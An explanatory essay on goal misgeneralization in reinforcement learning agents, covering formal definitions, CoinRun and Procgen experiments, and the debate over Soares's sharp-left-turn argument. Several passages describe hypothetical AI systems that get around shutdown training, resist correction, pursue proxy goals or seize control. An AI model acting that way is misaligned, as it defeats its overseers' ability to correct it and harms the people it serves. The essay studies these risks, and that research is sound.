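# Do capabilities generalize further than goals in generally capable reinforcement learning agents?

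## What does it mean for capabilities to generalize further than goals?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called an agent, observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, a number that its designers set high for the behavior they want. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward. Such agents can play video games, find their way through mazes, and carry out tasks in simulated 3D worlds. Researchers often train a single agent on many generated tasks, hoping it will also handle new ones.

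Some writers on AI risk predict that capabilities will generalize further than goals, meaning that as agents become more general, their skills will carry over into new situations but the goals they learned in training will not. An agent that loses its skill in an unfamiliar place bumps into walls and risks an accident. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) argues that an agent that keeps its skill but pursues the wrong goal is worse, because it can use everything it has learned to bring about a bad outcome.

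The prediction sounds like one claim. It is at least three, and they need quite different evidence.

### Levels, shifts and goals

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) write it as π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. The return is the total reward over an episode, which is one attempt at the task. Designers often discount later rewards so that they count for slightly less. The aim of training is to find a policy with a high expected return.

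Much research has tested agents in the same environment they trained in. Kirk and colleagues note that the resulting policies often do badly when the environment changes even slightly. To test generalization, researchers use programs to generate environments. In Procgen, a suite of simple games from OpenAI, a number called the seed determines the layout of each level. The standard protocol trains an agent on 200 levels of a game, then tests it on the full range. The training distribution is the set of levels an agent encounters in training and how often it encounters each.

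Test levels can come from that same distribution, in which case the agent faces new mazes of a familiar kind. The experimenter can instead change something about the levels, such as the colors, the size of the maze or the location of the reward, which is called a distribution shift. The test is zero-shot if the agent gets no further training on the new levels.

A "goal" here is a reward function, meaning any rule that assigns rewards to what happens, as in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025). The intended goal is the one the designers reward. A proxy goal is a different rule that calls for much the same behavior in most training levels and very different behavior in some others. If the coin in a game always lies at the right-hand end of the level during training, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" earn the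 same reward, so training does not distinguish between them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues make this precise by defining two kinds of level. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible return on the intended goal by more than a chosen margin. The dangerous kind of shift occurs when almost no levels in the training distribution are distinguishing but nearly all levels in the new distribution are.

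### What can happen to an agent that fetches coins

Suppose an agent has been trained to fetch that coin, and the coin is then moved somewhere else. If the agent jumps the pits, dodges the enemies and picks up the coin, it has kept both its skill and its goal. If it jumps and dodges just as well but runs past the coin and stops at the right-hand end, it has kept its skill but lost its goal. If it turns toward the coin and falls into the first pit, it has kept its goal but lost its skill. It may also lose both and jitter in a corner.

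Three of these agents score badly, and we cannot tell them apart by score alone. Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, therefore proposed splitting robustness into two axes, one for capabilities and one for alignment with the intended objective. Robustness had usually meant a single quantity, how well a system keeps working in new conditions. With two axes, more robustness is not always better, because an agent with the wrong objective may do less harm if new situations confuse it. Mikulik conceded that although performance on the intended objective is easy to measure, there was no obvious way to define the two separate axes in terms of measurable quantities.

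### Two working definitions

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent's capabilities generalize to new situations but its goal does not. Defining it precisely requires saying what it means for a policy to "pursue" a goal.

Langosco and colleagues take their answer from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which proposes that any system can be described in two ways. A system is a device when described by a table of its reactions to each situation, and an agent when described by what it optimizes. The two descriptions can be compared by how well they predict the system's behavior. A falling stone is easier to predict from physics than from a wish to reach the ground. Either description could suit a thermostat. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, only reacts to the current board, but "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description than a list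 of its weights.

To turn this into a calculation, take a trajectory τ, the record of what the system observed and did. Then compute how probable that record is under each kind of description:

A(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × w(R), summed over possible reward functions R

D(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × w(d), summed over possible devices d

The agent mixture, A(τ), is a weighted sum over the goals R that the system might have. Each term is the probability that a system pursuing R would produce the trajectory τ, weighted by w(R), the plausibility of R before τ is observed. The device mixture, D(τ), is the same kind of sum over fixed rules of reaction. If the agent and device descriptions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent as A(τ) / (A(τ) + D(τ)).

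Langosco and colleagues say a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it gets low reward in the shifted environment and A(τ) is greater than D(τ) on average over its trajectories there. The second condition means that the policy's behavior is still best explained as pursuing a goal. The same calculation also ranks the candidate goals by how well each explains the trajectory.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition meant to cover learning systems of any kind, and it does not use mixtures. A model is capable of a task in some setting if tuning it to do the task well there would take little training compared with learning the task from scratch. Its behavior is consistent with a goal if it does the task set by that goal well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal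 requires, but its behavior is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional.

The two definitions classify some cases differently. Suppose the experimenter moves the coin onto a high ledge that the agent can reach only with a kind of jump it never learned, and the agent runs expertly to the right-hand end. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, this is goal misgeneralization, because the agent gets low reward while clearly pursuing some goal. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it is a capability failure, because a small amount of tuning would not get the agent onto the ledge. Shah and colleagues' stricter definition seems better for judging which generalizes further, since it does not count a lack of skill as a failure of the goal, but it takes more work to apply. For their own examples, they used easier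 criteria, requiring that the model visibly retain skills and score close to the best possible on some non-trivial task.

Neither definition requires the network to represent a goal internally. Shah and colleagues say so explicitly, and Langosco and colleagues add that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization, in which a trained model itself optimizes for an objective of its own. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, reserve the term "internally represented goals" for policies that consistently choose actions by predicting whether those actions will lead to some favored outcome. An agent that always ends up in the right-hand corner may be choosing actions this way or may only have a strong habit of going right, and both definitions treat these cases alike.

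### The definition on a 20-by-20 grid

Langosco and colleagues checked their definition on a 20-by-20 grid with a start and a goal, a case small enough to compute. They compared four kinds of trajectory. In the first, the goal is where it always was in training, and the path runs straight to it. In the second, the goal has moved, but the path still runs straight to the old location. The third imitates a policy that has memorized a single route. From an unfamiliar start, it wanders at random for 50 steps unless it crosses the old route, which it then follows to the end. In the fourth, the path runs straight to the goal wherever the goal is.

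The agent mixture covered every accessible square as a possible goal, all equally likely beforehand, and allowed for some proportion of wrong moves. The devices were tables of reactions that take in only the kind of square directly ahead. The results, with probabilities given as negative logarithms so that a smaller number means a better explanation, were these:

| Trajectory | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Probability of being an agent |
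|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, path to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, skill lost | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust, path to the goal anywhere | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The last column follows from the gap between the two columns before it. For the misdirected path, the gap is about 16 in favor of the agent mixture, which makes that explanation millions of times more likely. For the wandering path, the gap is about 3 the other way, which by itself would give roughly 0.05, and rounding in the published figures can account for the difference from 0.0674. The misdirected and robust paths both get 0.9999, as they should, because this half of the definition covers only whether the system is pursuing a goal. Low reward then distinguishes the misdirected path from the robust one.

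This is a modest test because no neural network produced the paths. Langosco and colleagues scripted them by rule, making the wandering path close to random and the other three perfect shortest paths. The formula sorts these clean cases correctly, but the test doesn't show how it would sort a half-competent trained agent. The result also depends on which devices the experimenter allows. Orseau and colleagues point out that if a device can be any computer program, some of those programs will contain an agent, so the device description is never worse than the agent description by more than a fixed amount.

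The method is also hard to scale. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tried it only in small gridworlds. Langosco and colleagues concede that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that a sensible prior over goals is hard to write down. In their own video-game experiments, they watched what the agents did and proposed a proxy goal that would explain it, rather than computing the mixtures.

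### Three claims in one sentence

"Capabilities generalize further than goals" can mean that, for some agents and some distribution shifts, capabilities generalize and the goal does not. A single clean example proves this existence claim.

Generalizing further can also mean that capabilities survive distribution shifts more often than goals do. This is a claim about a whole population of shifts, so testing it requires a sample chosen without regard to the results.

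It can also mean that the gap widens as agents grow more capable. This trend claim is closest to what Nate Soares, a writer on AI risk, calls the "sharp left turn", a predicted point at which capabilities generalize far beyond training and alignment does not. A commenter under *2-D Robustness* suggested that capability failures might go away with scale while alignment failures get worse. Ngo and colleagues give a mechanism for part of this trend. They consider an agent that plans with two learned models, one of how the world responds to its actions and one of which outcomes earn reward. Improving the first model should make the agent more competent in new situations, but if the second is biased, the agent also plans more competently toward the wrong outcomes.

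That mechanism supports a weaker version of the trend claim than the slogan suggests. The agent's goal is no further off than before, but the agent pursues it more effectively, so the error does more harm. The difference may not matter to someone worried about consequences, but it matters to an experimenter, because "goals go wrong more often in capable agents" and "wrong goals matter more in capable agents" require different measurements.

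Shah and colleagues acknowledged that their examples give little information about how likely goal misgeneralization is in practice, because they designed many of them to display it. They called for more systematic work that would vary, at test time, the features that stay fixed throughout training and count what fraction lead to goal misgeneralization. They also wanted to know how the problem changes with scale. These two questions closely match the frequency claim and the trend claim, respectively.

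### Why a pile of goal failures is not enough

It is hard to count how often capabilities generalize further than goals, because an observer can recognize a wrong goal only when the agent is still competent enough to pursue it. This follows from the definitions and is not a finding of any of these experiments. If the agent runs smoothly past the coin, an observer can see what it is heading for, but not if it jitters in a corner. Shah and colleagues give a real case of the second kind. When they flipped an agent's view of a 3D world upside down, it got stuck in one place near the top of the map, and its behavior doesn't show whether it still had the goal of visiting colored spheres in the right order.

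Cases where an agent keeps its goal but loses its skill are therefore mostly classed as general capability failures, while cases where it keeps its skill but loses its goal stand out and get their own name. This makes it hard to tell whether skills survive more often than goals. Suppose an agent goes through 100 different shifts. In 60 it does what its designers intended, in 15 it competently pursues something else, and in 25 it fails to act competently at all. Its skill survived in 75 shifts. Its goal survived in the first 60 and in an unknown number of the last 25, so the total is between 60 and 85. Skill survived more often than the goal only if the agent kept its goal in fewer than 15 of those 25 shifts, though the 15 goal failures occurred regardless.

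Skills survive more often than goals exactly when cases of "skill kept, goal lost" outnumber cases of "goal kept, skill lost". Only the first kind is easy to count. But if goal failures outnumber all capability failures across a given set of shifts, an experimenter can be sure the frequency claim holds for those shifts without knowing whether the agents that lost their skills kept their goals. A collection of goal failures with no count of capability failures establishes only the existence claim.

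Even a full count of capability and goal failures depends on which shifts the researcher chose. In the Procgen game CoinRun, agents trained with the coin at the end of the level ran past it when it was placed elsewhere. Moving the coin tests almost nothing except the goal, because the jumping and dodging stay the same, while flipping the image tests the agent's perception but not its goal. A researcher could produce nearly any ratio of the two failures by choosing more of one kind of shift. The two failures may also come from different levels. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted capability failures on the training environments and goal failures on the shifted ones.

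Counting goal failures can mislead when testing the trend claim, because the count can rise with capability even if goals generalize no worse. If a weak agent keeps its skill in 40 shifts out of 100 and a strong one keeps it in 80, and each has the wrong goal in a quarter of cases whether or not its skill survives, the experimenter will record 10 goal failures for the weak agent and 20 for the strong one, since a goal failure counts only when the skill survives. Dividing by the number of shifts in which skill survived gives a rate of a quarter for both. In practice, though, the shifts a weak agent can handle will tend to be milder, so even these rates are not directly comparable.

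An older theoretical result underlies this problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats behavior as the product of a hidden reward function and a hidden planner that turns it into actions. It proves that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. An agent that walks into a pit might be seeking coins badly or seeking pits well. Watching it in more environments does not determine which, and neither does a preference for simple explanations, because a planner that minimizes the negated reward predicts the same behavior as one that maximizes the original, at about the same complexity. Choosing between the explanations requires an assumption about the planner.

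In the grid, the agent mixture in Langosco and colleagues' formula assumes that a system takes the best move toward its goal, apart from some random slips. A system with a definite goal but systematically bad technique does not fit this assumption, and the formula will tend to class it as a device. The definition therefore has no clear place for the case of "goal kept, skill lost".

Capability generalization and goal generalization may not be fully separable. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes this point about agents that propose targets for themselves and then estimate whether they can reach them. Judging a target requires understanding whether and how the agent could reach it, which is itself a capability. When that judgment fails in a new situation, the agent pursues a bad target, and the same fault counts as a failure of both capability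 and goal generalization.

Measurement is still possible in some cases. The commenter on Mikulik's post who suggested that capability failures might go away with scale also pointed out that Armstrong and Mindermann only rule out inferring goals from behavior without further assumptions, and that people usually have further information. Some robots plan by searching for actions that score well under a hand-written reward function. In an unfamiliar setting, the search may be too hard and the robot may fail, but the reward function in its code is unchanged, so we can see that the robot kept its goal and lost its capability. A trained network's goal isn't written in its code, but partial failures can provide evidence about it, as when an agent heads toward the coin every time and falls in the pit.

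Experimenters can also record the outcomes separately. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested maze agents on pairs of objects for 100 episodes per pair. They logged how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps, so that failing to reach either object would not be mistaken for a preference. Even then, "neither" covers both agents that cannot find their way and agents that do not value either object enough to go to it.

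## Why do sharp-left-turn arguments predict this, and what do critics answer?

The sharp-left-turn argument in Soares (2022), *A central AI alignment problem*, is that training pushes very different systems toward the same general skills but not toward the goals their designers intended. Soares writes of "alignment" rather than goals, a term that here covers both the objective a system pursues and the restraints its makers train into it, such as letting them switch it off.

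He is writing about a future AI that masters fields like physics and bioengineering well enough to threaten the whole world. Game-playing agents are far less capable, but his arguments are about training in general, so experiments with games can provide evidence about some of them.

### The argument step by step

The argument has four premises:

1. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. A simple logical structure underlies these lessons, much as a few laws of arithmetic underlie endless facts about adding and dividing bags of apples.
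2. Training therefore pulls systems toward general competence from many starting points. Soares compares this to a well that they slide into, and a system need not slide far to do impressive things.
3. What a competent system optimizes for is a free parameter. Nothing of similar strength pulls it toward the objective its designers prefer.
4. Competence works against trained restraints. Staying switched on helps with almost any objective, so a system able to work this out has a reason to get around its training to accept being switched off.

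Soares concludes that capabilities generalize further than alignment "once capabilities start to generalize real well", which he expects. If the free parameter were the only problem, an agent whose designers happened to instill the right objective might keep it. The claim that competence works against restraints is more worrying, because it implies that good behavior already achieved in training will break down.

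Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague of Soares, gave a reason in *AGI Ruin* why nothing would pull the objective toward the intended one. When a system has a wrong belief, its predictions fail, and training corrects the belief. A proxy goal that fits every training case causes no such failure, so training has nothing to correct. Steven Byrnes (2025) quotes this argument in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate.

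*Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Krakovna, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) breaks the argument into three main claims: an AI system's capabilities generalize to many domains without tuning for each one, alignment techniques that used to work fail during this transition, and humans cannot step in to prevent it or fix the system in time. It lists as optional the claims that skills in all domains generalize at the same time and that they do so in a sudden jump. Someone who expects slow progress can therefore still accept most of the argument.

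Krakovna and colleagues also proposed ways in which capabilities might generalize that far. In most of them, the system does much of its learning or reasoning outside the training process, for instance by writing notes to itself. Training might also find a general method of learning that replaces a collection of narrow tricks. Researchers have deliberately used meta-reinforcement learning to train game agents to adapt within a task, though on a far smaller scale.

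### A lab that finds alignment easy

Soares illustrates the argument with a fictional lab, OpenMind, that trains AI systems in many video games and simulated worlds. The systems learn to pursue objectives the operators describe in English. The staff conclude that alignment was easy because the systems let certain characters remove them from a game (a stand-in for accepting shutdown), stop strip-mining in Minecraft, and answer moral questions as well as any other kind.

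In the scenario, one system then takes the sharp left turn. OpenMind had used similar methods to train it to accept shutdown and to stop convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely. The training against self-deception generalizes well, but the shutdown training fails. Seeing bad situations accurately helps with almost any objective, while accepting shutdown interferes with most of them. The argument therefore predicts that habits useful for any objective will survive and that habits that interfere with the system's objective will not.

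Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favored apes with high inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success in passing on their genes, both directly and through relatives. The apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good. They lacked the abstract thought needed to reason about fitness. Humans later gained that ability, but they kept eating and mating for the old reasons, and they invented condoms. Soares argues that human capabilities generalized far enough to land people on the Moon, while the match between human desires and genetic fitness broke down.

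### A better planner with the wrong target

Ngo and colleagues describe a planner that is much closer to reinforcement learning than evolution is. In this planner, a better model of the world can help the agent pursue outcomes that a biased reward model scores highly. PlaNet, a real agent of this kind, generates many possible sequences of actions at each step. It uses its transition model to predict where each would lead, scores the results with its reward model, and refines its plan toward the sequences that score best.

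Suppose such an agent trains in levels where coins are the only round objects, and its reward model learns to assign one point to touching anything round. At first its transition model is crude, and its plans succeed 30% of the time. After more training they succeed 90% of the time, so its average score rises from 0.3 to 0.9. In new levels where the only round objects are mines that each subtract a point, the early version averages −0.3 and the later one −0.9. The reward model is equally wrong in both versions, so the later one scores lower only because it plans better.

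The two models also get different feedback. After every action, the agent can compare the transition model's prediction with what happened, even in a level without rewards. It can check the reward model only where designers supply rewards, and in the coin levels that model's predictions would have been right every time. An agent that keeps learning in a new environment could therefore improve its transition model without correcting its error about the goal.

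This argument doesn't require a sudden jump or resistance to shutdown, so it is easier to test than Soares's. But it does assume that the agent has separate models for predicting and for valuing, and many game agents are model-free, meaning that training adjusts how a network chooses actions without building an explicit model of the world. Ngo and colleagues offer the planner as an aid to intuition and say it is an open question how far model-free networks plan implicitly. They cite some evidence that the ingredients of planning can appear, including networks in a simple car-racing game that learned to predict the results of actions without being trained to.

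They also say more than Soares about which goals an agent is likely to learn. All else equal, they expect it to learn the goals most consistently correlated with reward. Training on a wider range of tasks should break many accidental correlations between reward and features of the environment, but those common to most tasks would survive. For example, many real tasks require acquiring resources, so varied training might reinforce doing so as a goal in itself.

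### Is evolution a fair comparison?

The best-known criticism of the evolution analogy, Pope's (2023) *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, concerns why human capabilities rose so quickly. Pope points out that animals learn throughout their lives, and that each generation collectively performs many billions of learning steps. Nearly all of this learning is lost when the animals die, and natural selection only slightly changes the balance of traits in the next generation. Humans began to pass on much of what they learned through culture, so knowledge accumulated. On this account, human capabilities rose quickly because culture fixed an enormous inefficiency particular to evolution, and AI training has no such inefficiency to fix.

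According to Pope, a developer would get a sharp left turn for the same reasons only by choosing to create a learning process inside the AI whose objective doesn't include human values, give it billions of times more optimization power than the training process around it, and let it run without supervision.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objected that a historical event can still be useful evidence even if we can explain why it happened. Otherwise, he argued, we would have to throw out most comparisons between different kinds of cases. A commenter on Mowshowitz's response defended Pope using Pope's example of EVO-Inc, an invented carmaker that fits landmines as hubcaps. The commenter argued that the outcomes at EVO-Inc are not evidence about other carmakers, however similar they look, if the causes of those outcomes are absent elsewhere.

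Pope seems right that evolution is weak evidence for a sudden jump. But the DeepMind team listed the jump as an optional part of the argument, and Soares also uses evolution to show that a process can select hard for one thing and produce minds that want something else. How culture accumulates has little bearing on that second use. Byrnes adds that Pope's account of human progress omits people's ability to judge which ideas hold up and build on them, rather than just pass them on, and that an AI that gained those abilities might still advance very fast.

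Other critics deny that human goals diverged in any important way from what evolution selects for. In *Evolution Solved Alignment*, Jacob Cannell (2023) observes that intelligence enormously increased humans' genetic success. He argues that if intelligence commonly caused such a divergence, we should find traces, such as ruined cities, of other species that became intelligent and then died out because they no longer reproduced enough, but we find none.

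Cannell and Soares can both be right because they measure different things. Cannell counts descendants, whereas Soares asks what humans are trying to bring about. A proxy goal can score well for a long time if conditions continue to favor it. Byrnes illustrates this with an imaginary designer, Ev, who built humans 100,000 years ago to maximize their genetic fitness. She returns today to find birth control, ice cream, and people exploring video-game landscapes from their sofas. She would certainly be surprised, but whether she would be pleased depends on exactly what she wanted, which the story leaves open. Human technology is still changing, so conditions that favor a proxy goal now may not last.

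One commenter under Soares's essay also questioned what in evolution corresponds to training. The commenter argued that evolution built reward circuits, and each brain learned its values from those circuits during its own lifetime, rather than being rewarded for genetic fitness. To see how far learned goals stray from a training signal, we should therefore compare people's values with what activates their reward circuits, and that gap may be much smaller. Byrnes also prefers this comparison, treating the genome as the programmers' code and a human lifetime as a training run. It fits reinforcement learning far better, though it does not address Ev's surprise.

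### Do skilled agents have to become single-minded?

Soares's claim that competence works against restraints assumes that a system skilled enough to do science will also pursue its objective consistently enough to resist correction. A commenter on his essay accepted that accurate thinking, as in solving scientific problems, may well have a common structure, and that coherent pursuit of goals, which would include avoiding shutdown, may well have one too. But the commenter asked why an AI should not learn something close to the first structure long before it learns the second.

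The commenter understood Yudkowsky to hold that the two abilities have basically the same structure, and replied with an analogy from physics. Before the industrial revolution, someone who knew that matter and energy are fundamentally the same might have predicted that machines able to harness vast amounts of energy would soon create vast amounts of matter. The premise is true, but making even a person-sized pile of matter takes an enormous amount of energy. Similarly, two abilities can share a deep structure and still arrive at very different times.

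Defenders of the argument reply by pointing to how training works. *Sharp Left Turn*, a later review of Soares's essay, stresses that he was describing particular dynamics, not merely noting that capabilities have so far generalized more than alignment. The proposed dynamic in reinforcement learning is that training favors more coherent agents because they earn more reward, but does not favor preserving the goals an agent had when it was less coherent. Coherence would then increase with skill because the designers reward both.

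How much an agent benefits from coherence depends on its tasks. An agent that runs a company for years might benefit from protecting itself and its plans. A maze agent whose episode ends after a few hundred steps gains nothing from planning beyond that, and usually no one in the maze can switch it off. If coherence develops because tasks reward it, agents trained on short games are unlikely to show it.

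### Could goals generalize further than skills?

Some critics think Soares has the asymmetry backward. Beren Millidge argued this in a 2024 essay, *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities*, and Byrnes presents its main point alongside similar views from Pope. The argument is that it is generally much easier to work out what people want to happen than how to make it happen. Byrnes, for example, firmly opposes making a super-plague even though he doesn't know how to make one. People can therefore teach an AI preferences about things nobody can yet do, and the AI can apply them well beyond its own abilities. If it is unsure, it can ask or act cautiously.

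This challenges the claim that nothing pulls a system toward the right objective, because human judgments about outcomes are plentiful and could do so. It also exposes a weakness in the comparison with evolution, which had no mechanism for communicating an objective to apes.

But an AI can know what people want without wanting it. Predicting human preferences is a skill, and Soares already expects skills to generalize. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* bases this reply on inductive bias, training's tendency to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Neural networks are biased toward simplicity, which makes intelligent behavior likely to generalize. The essay argues that this bias does less to make behavior in line with human values generalize, and that the main obstacle is not an AI's confusion about what its supervisors want. Ngo and colleagues argue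 similarly that the training algorithm selects a model's goals for high reward and for whatever else its biases favor, such as simplicity, and that the model does not choose them after considering what its developers meant.

Millidge's argument therefore works best where the AI's objective really is to satisfy the preferences it has learned. Experiments are needed to show whether training produces such an objective. In one discouraging result, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training language models on documents about aligned AI changed their behavior in tests close to that training, but not in more realistic chat and agent tests.

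Another commenter under Soares's essay thought that alignment would generalize better in an AI that plans than it did in evolution, though "not nearly enough to solve the problem". Evolution selects whole patterns of behavior by their results, while such an AI can learn a model of the world, a reward function and a plan separately. The commenter expected planning to generalize best, since the AI can test a plan in any situation it can imagine, limited only by computing power. The model of the world also has an advantage because observations contradict false models, although it could still be wrong in a few special places where mistakes are serious. The reward function is harder to get right because what people want is complicated and the examples they give may contain systematic errors.

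Even someone who argues that AI has an advantage over evolution concedes this. Separating the parts gives designers a clear place to put the goal, but the goal is still the part most likely to go wrong in a new situation.

### How much will the AI do on its own?

Byrnes thinks the two sides disagree partly because they picture different kinds of AI. Those who expect alignment to generalize further tend to picture an AI that helps people with tasks under close supervision. If it is robustly motivated to be obedient or helpful, that motivation can guide it in many situations. Those who expect capabilities to generalize further picture an AI that keeps learning on its own, and they doubt that the motivation would survive.

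By "learning by itself", Byrnes means gaining knowledge without being given new data. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics than when they went in, because they would produce ideas, judge which ones made sense and build on those. An AI that could do this in every field would keep discovering options its training never covered, so its own progress would create the distribution shift.

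Byrnes considers several grounds for optimism. Humans might take part in every step, clarifying what they want as new options appear. He doubts this will last, because developers will eventually build AI that can do the whole process without them. The AI's good motivations might still persist while it works alone, and he thinks the outcome in that case is neither fine by default nor doomed. Developers can also test AI before release, monitor it and try to read its internal workings, whereas Ev did none of this during her 100,000 years away. He considers this an important difference but is still mostly pessimistic.

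A commenter under Byrnes's review was more hopeful, arguing that AI developers can give their systems a very detailed account of what humans care about, including law, philosophy and millions of personal stories, whereas evolution gave humans a few crude desires. The commenter also expected capabilities to grow gradually enough for developers to learn from each generation of models. Byrnes replied that no one has yet tested how an AI's motives will hold up once it learns autonomously, and that observing systems from before that transition cannot settle the question.

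Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Part of their argument is roughly that current methods will give an AI a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce rewarded behavior in training. In their view, the world that best satisfied those drives would contain almost nothing humans value, and a superintelligent AI could bring it about. This version relies less on alignment breaking suddenly, because they think small differences between the learned drives and the intended ones are enough to lead to that outcome if the AI becomes powerful enough to pursue its drives to the limit.

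In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) objects that this argument addresses the wrong question. An AI whose ideal world would horrify us may still follow instructions and turn down chances to seize control. Safety depends on how it behaves on the inputs it actually receives, and developers can limit its options as well as shape its motives. Carlsmith is interested in using the labor of such AIs safely, which demands less than giving one of them control of the future and relying on it to have the right goals.

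This makes the problem more tractable, because a goal then has to generalize only across a particular range of situations. But some of those situations are hard to rehearse. Developers cannot safely give a powerful AI a real chance to take control as a test, so the first such chance will be at least partly new to it. Carlsmith's standard is easier to meet than Yudkowsky and Soares's, but meeting it still depends on how trained behavior generalizes to situations outside training.

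### What should we expect from game-playing agents?

Soares said in advance that he would not count some kinds of evidence against his argument. If a language model learns to answer moral questions as well as other questions, he thinks that is little evidence about how hard alignment is. He notes that chimps follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that this does not make an enhanced chimp more likely than an enhanced squirrel to give up its hunger drive once it understands genetic fitness. He expects AI to improve on various measures of alignment before the sharp left turn, giving people a false sense of security.

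He anticipated the objection that this makes his view unfalsifiable. He answered that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and that seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn might too, though he couldn't say what those thresholds were. He also conceded that people who are skeptical now are likely to remain so until it is too late, because he thinks most of the early warning evidence has already appeared. He called this inconvenient, and it does mean that experiments on present agents could do very little to refute the full argument.

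An agent that keeps its intended goal through hundreds of unfamiliar levels is therefore consistent with Soares's argument, since his imaginary lab had agents like that. But the same reasoning limits how much the failures support him. An agent that runs past a coin shows that training can leave the goal undetermined, which is one of his premises. But the agent has not made a leap in general competence or worked out that a trained restraint stands in its way, and the premise could be true even if no sharp left turn ever happens.

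Some of the premises do imply predictions about games. If varied tasks teach common lessons, agents trained on a great many of them should cope with tasks quite unlike any they have seen. Agents that learned only separate tricks, however varied their training, would count against this. If nothing reliably pulls goals toward the intended one, agents whose training fits two goals equally well should not consistently learn the one their designers intended. If they did, across many games and without help from the designers, there would be a pull that Soares says does not exist, at least at that level of ability.

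His view does not require that goals fail at any particular rate in such agents, or that the agents resist correction. The argument also does not imply that a slightly better maze agent must have a slightly worse goal.

The planner argument makes a more exact prediction for both weak and strong agents. In levels like those with the mines, improving only an agent's transition model should lower its score on the intended goal.

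## What do Procgen games show about skills and goals?

It is only worth asking whether an agent's goal carries over to new levels if its skill does too. In 2018 there was reason to doubt that skill carried over, since an agent could master ten levels of a video game and fail badly on the eleventh.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game CoinRun to measure how well agents generalize. The character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. The only reward is a fixed amount for getting the coin. A level ends when the character gets the coin, hits an obstacle and dies, or uses up 1,000 steps.

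### How many levels does an agent need?

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one on an unlimited supply, which came to about two million different levels. Each agent trained for 256 million steps. They then tested it on levels it had never seen, and they repeated the whole experiment five times. With a 15-layer image-processing network called IMPALA-CNN, the agents solved these percentages of levels:

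| Levels in training | Training levels solved | New levels solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

An agent trained on only 100 levels solved nearly all of them but failed a third of new ones. Training on 4,000 levels closed most of the gap between training levels and new ones. The network mattered too, since a smaller, older one also solved about 67% of new levels after training on 100, but only 88% after training on 16,000.

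In some games, agents need far more training levels to generalize. Cobbe and colleagues also built a maze game in which the agent sees only the nine-by-nine patch of squares around it and has to remember the rest. Agents trained on 16,000 of these mazes solved 99% of them but only 87% of new ones. The gap shrank to about one percentage point with 64,000 training mazes and disappeared by 128,000.

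Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, then added fifteen more games to make Procgen. In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much worse on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, scores on the training levels also rose once the training set was large enough. They think this is probably because the range of levels acts as a natural curriculum.

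An agent can appear to learn a game while gaining very little general skill, as one experiment by Cobbe and colleagues shows. They gave agents a fixed sequence of levels, and the agents moved on to the next level only after completing the current one. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers then put the levels in random order, the agents' scores showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

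### Where scores stand now

Scores on new levels have since improved, but the gap remains. In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) changed one step in IMPALA-CNN to average each visual feature over the whole image, which makes the agent less sensitive to where things appear. Their largest network scored 17% higher than IMPALA-CNN on new Procgen levels, with 35% fewer parameters. The agents still did worse on new levels than on their training levels.

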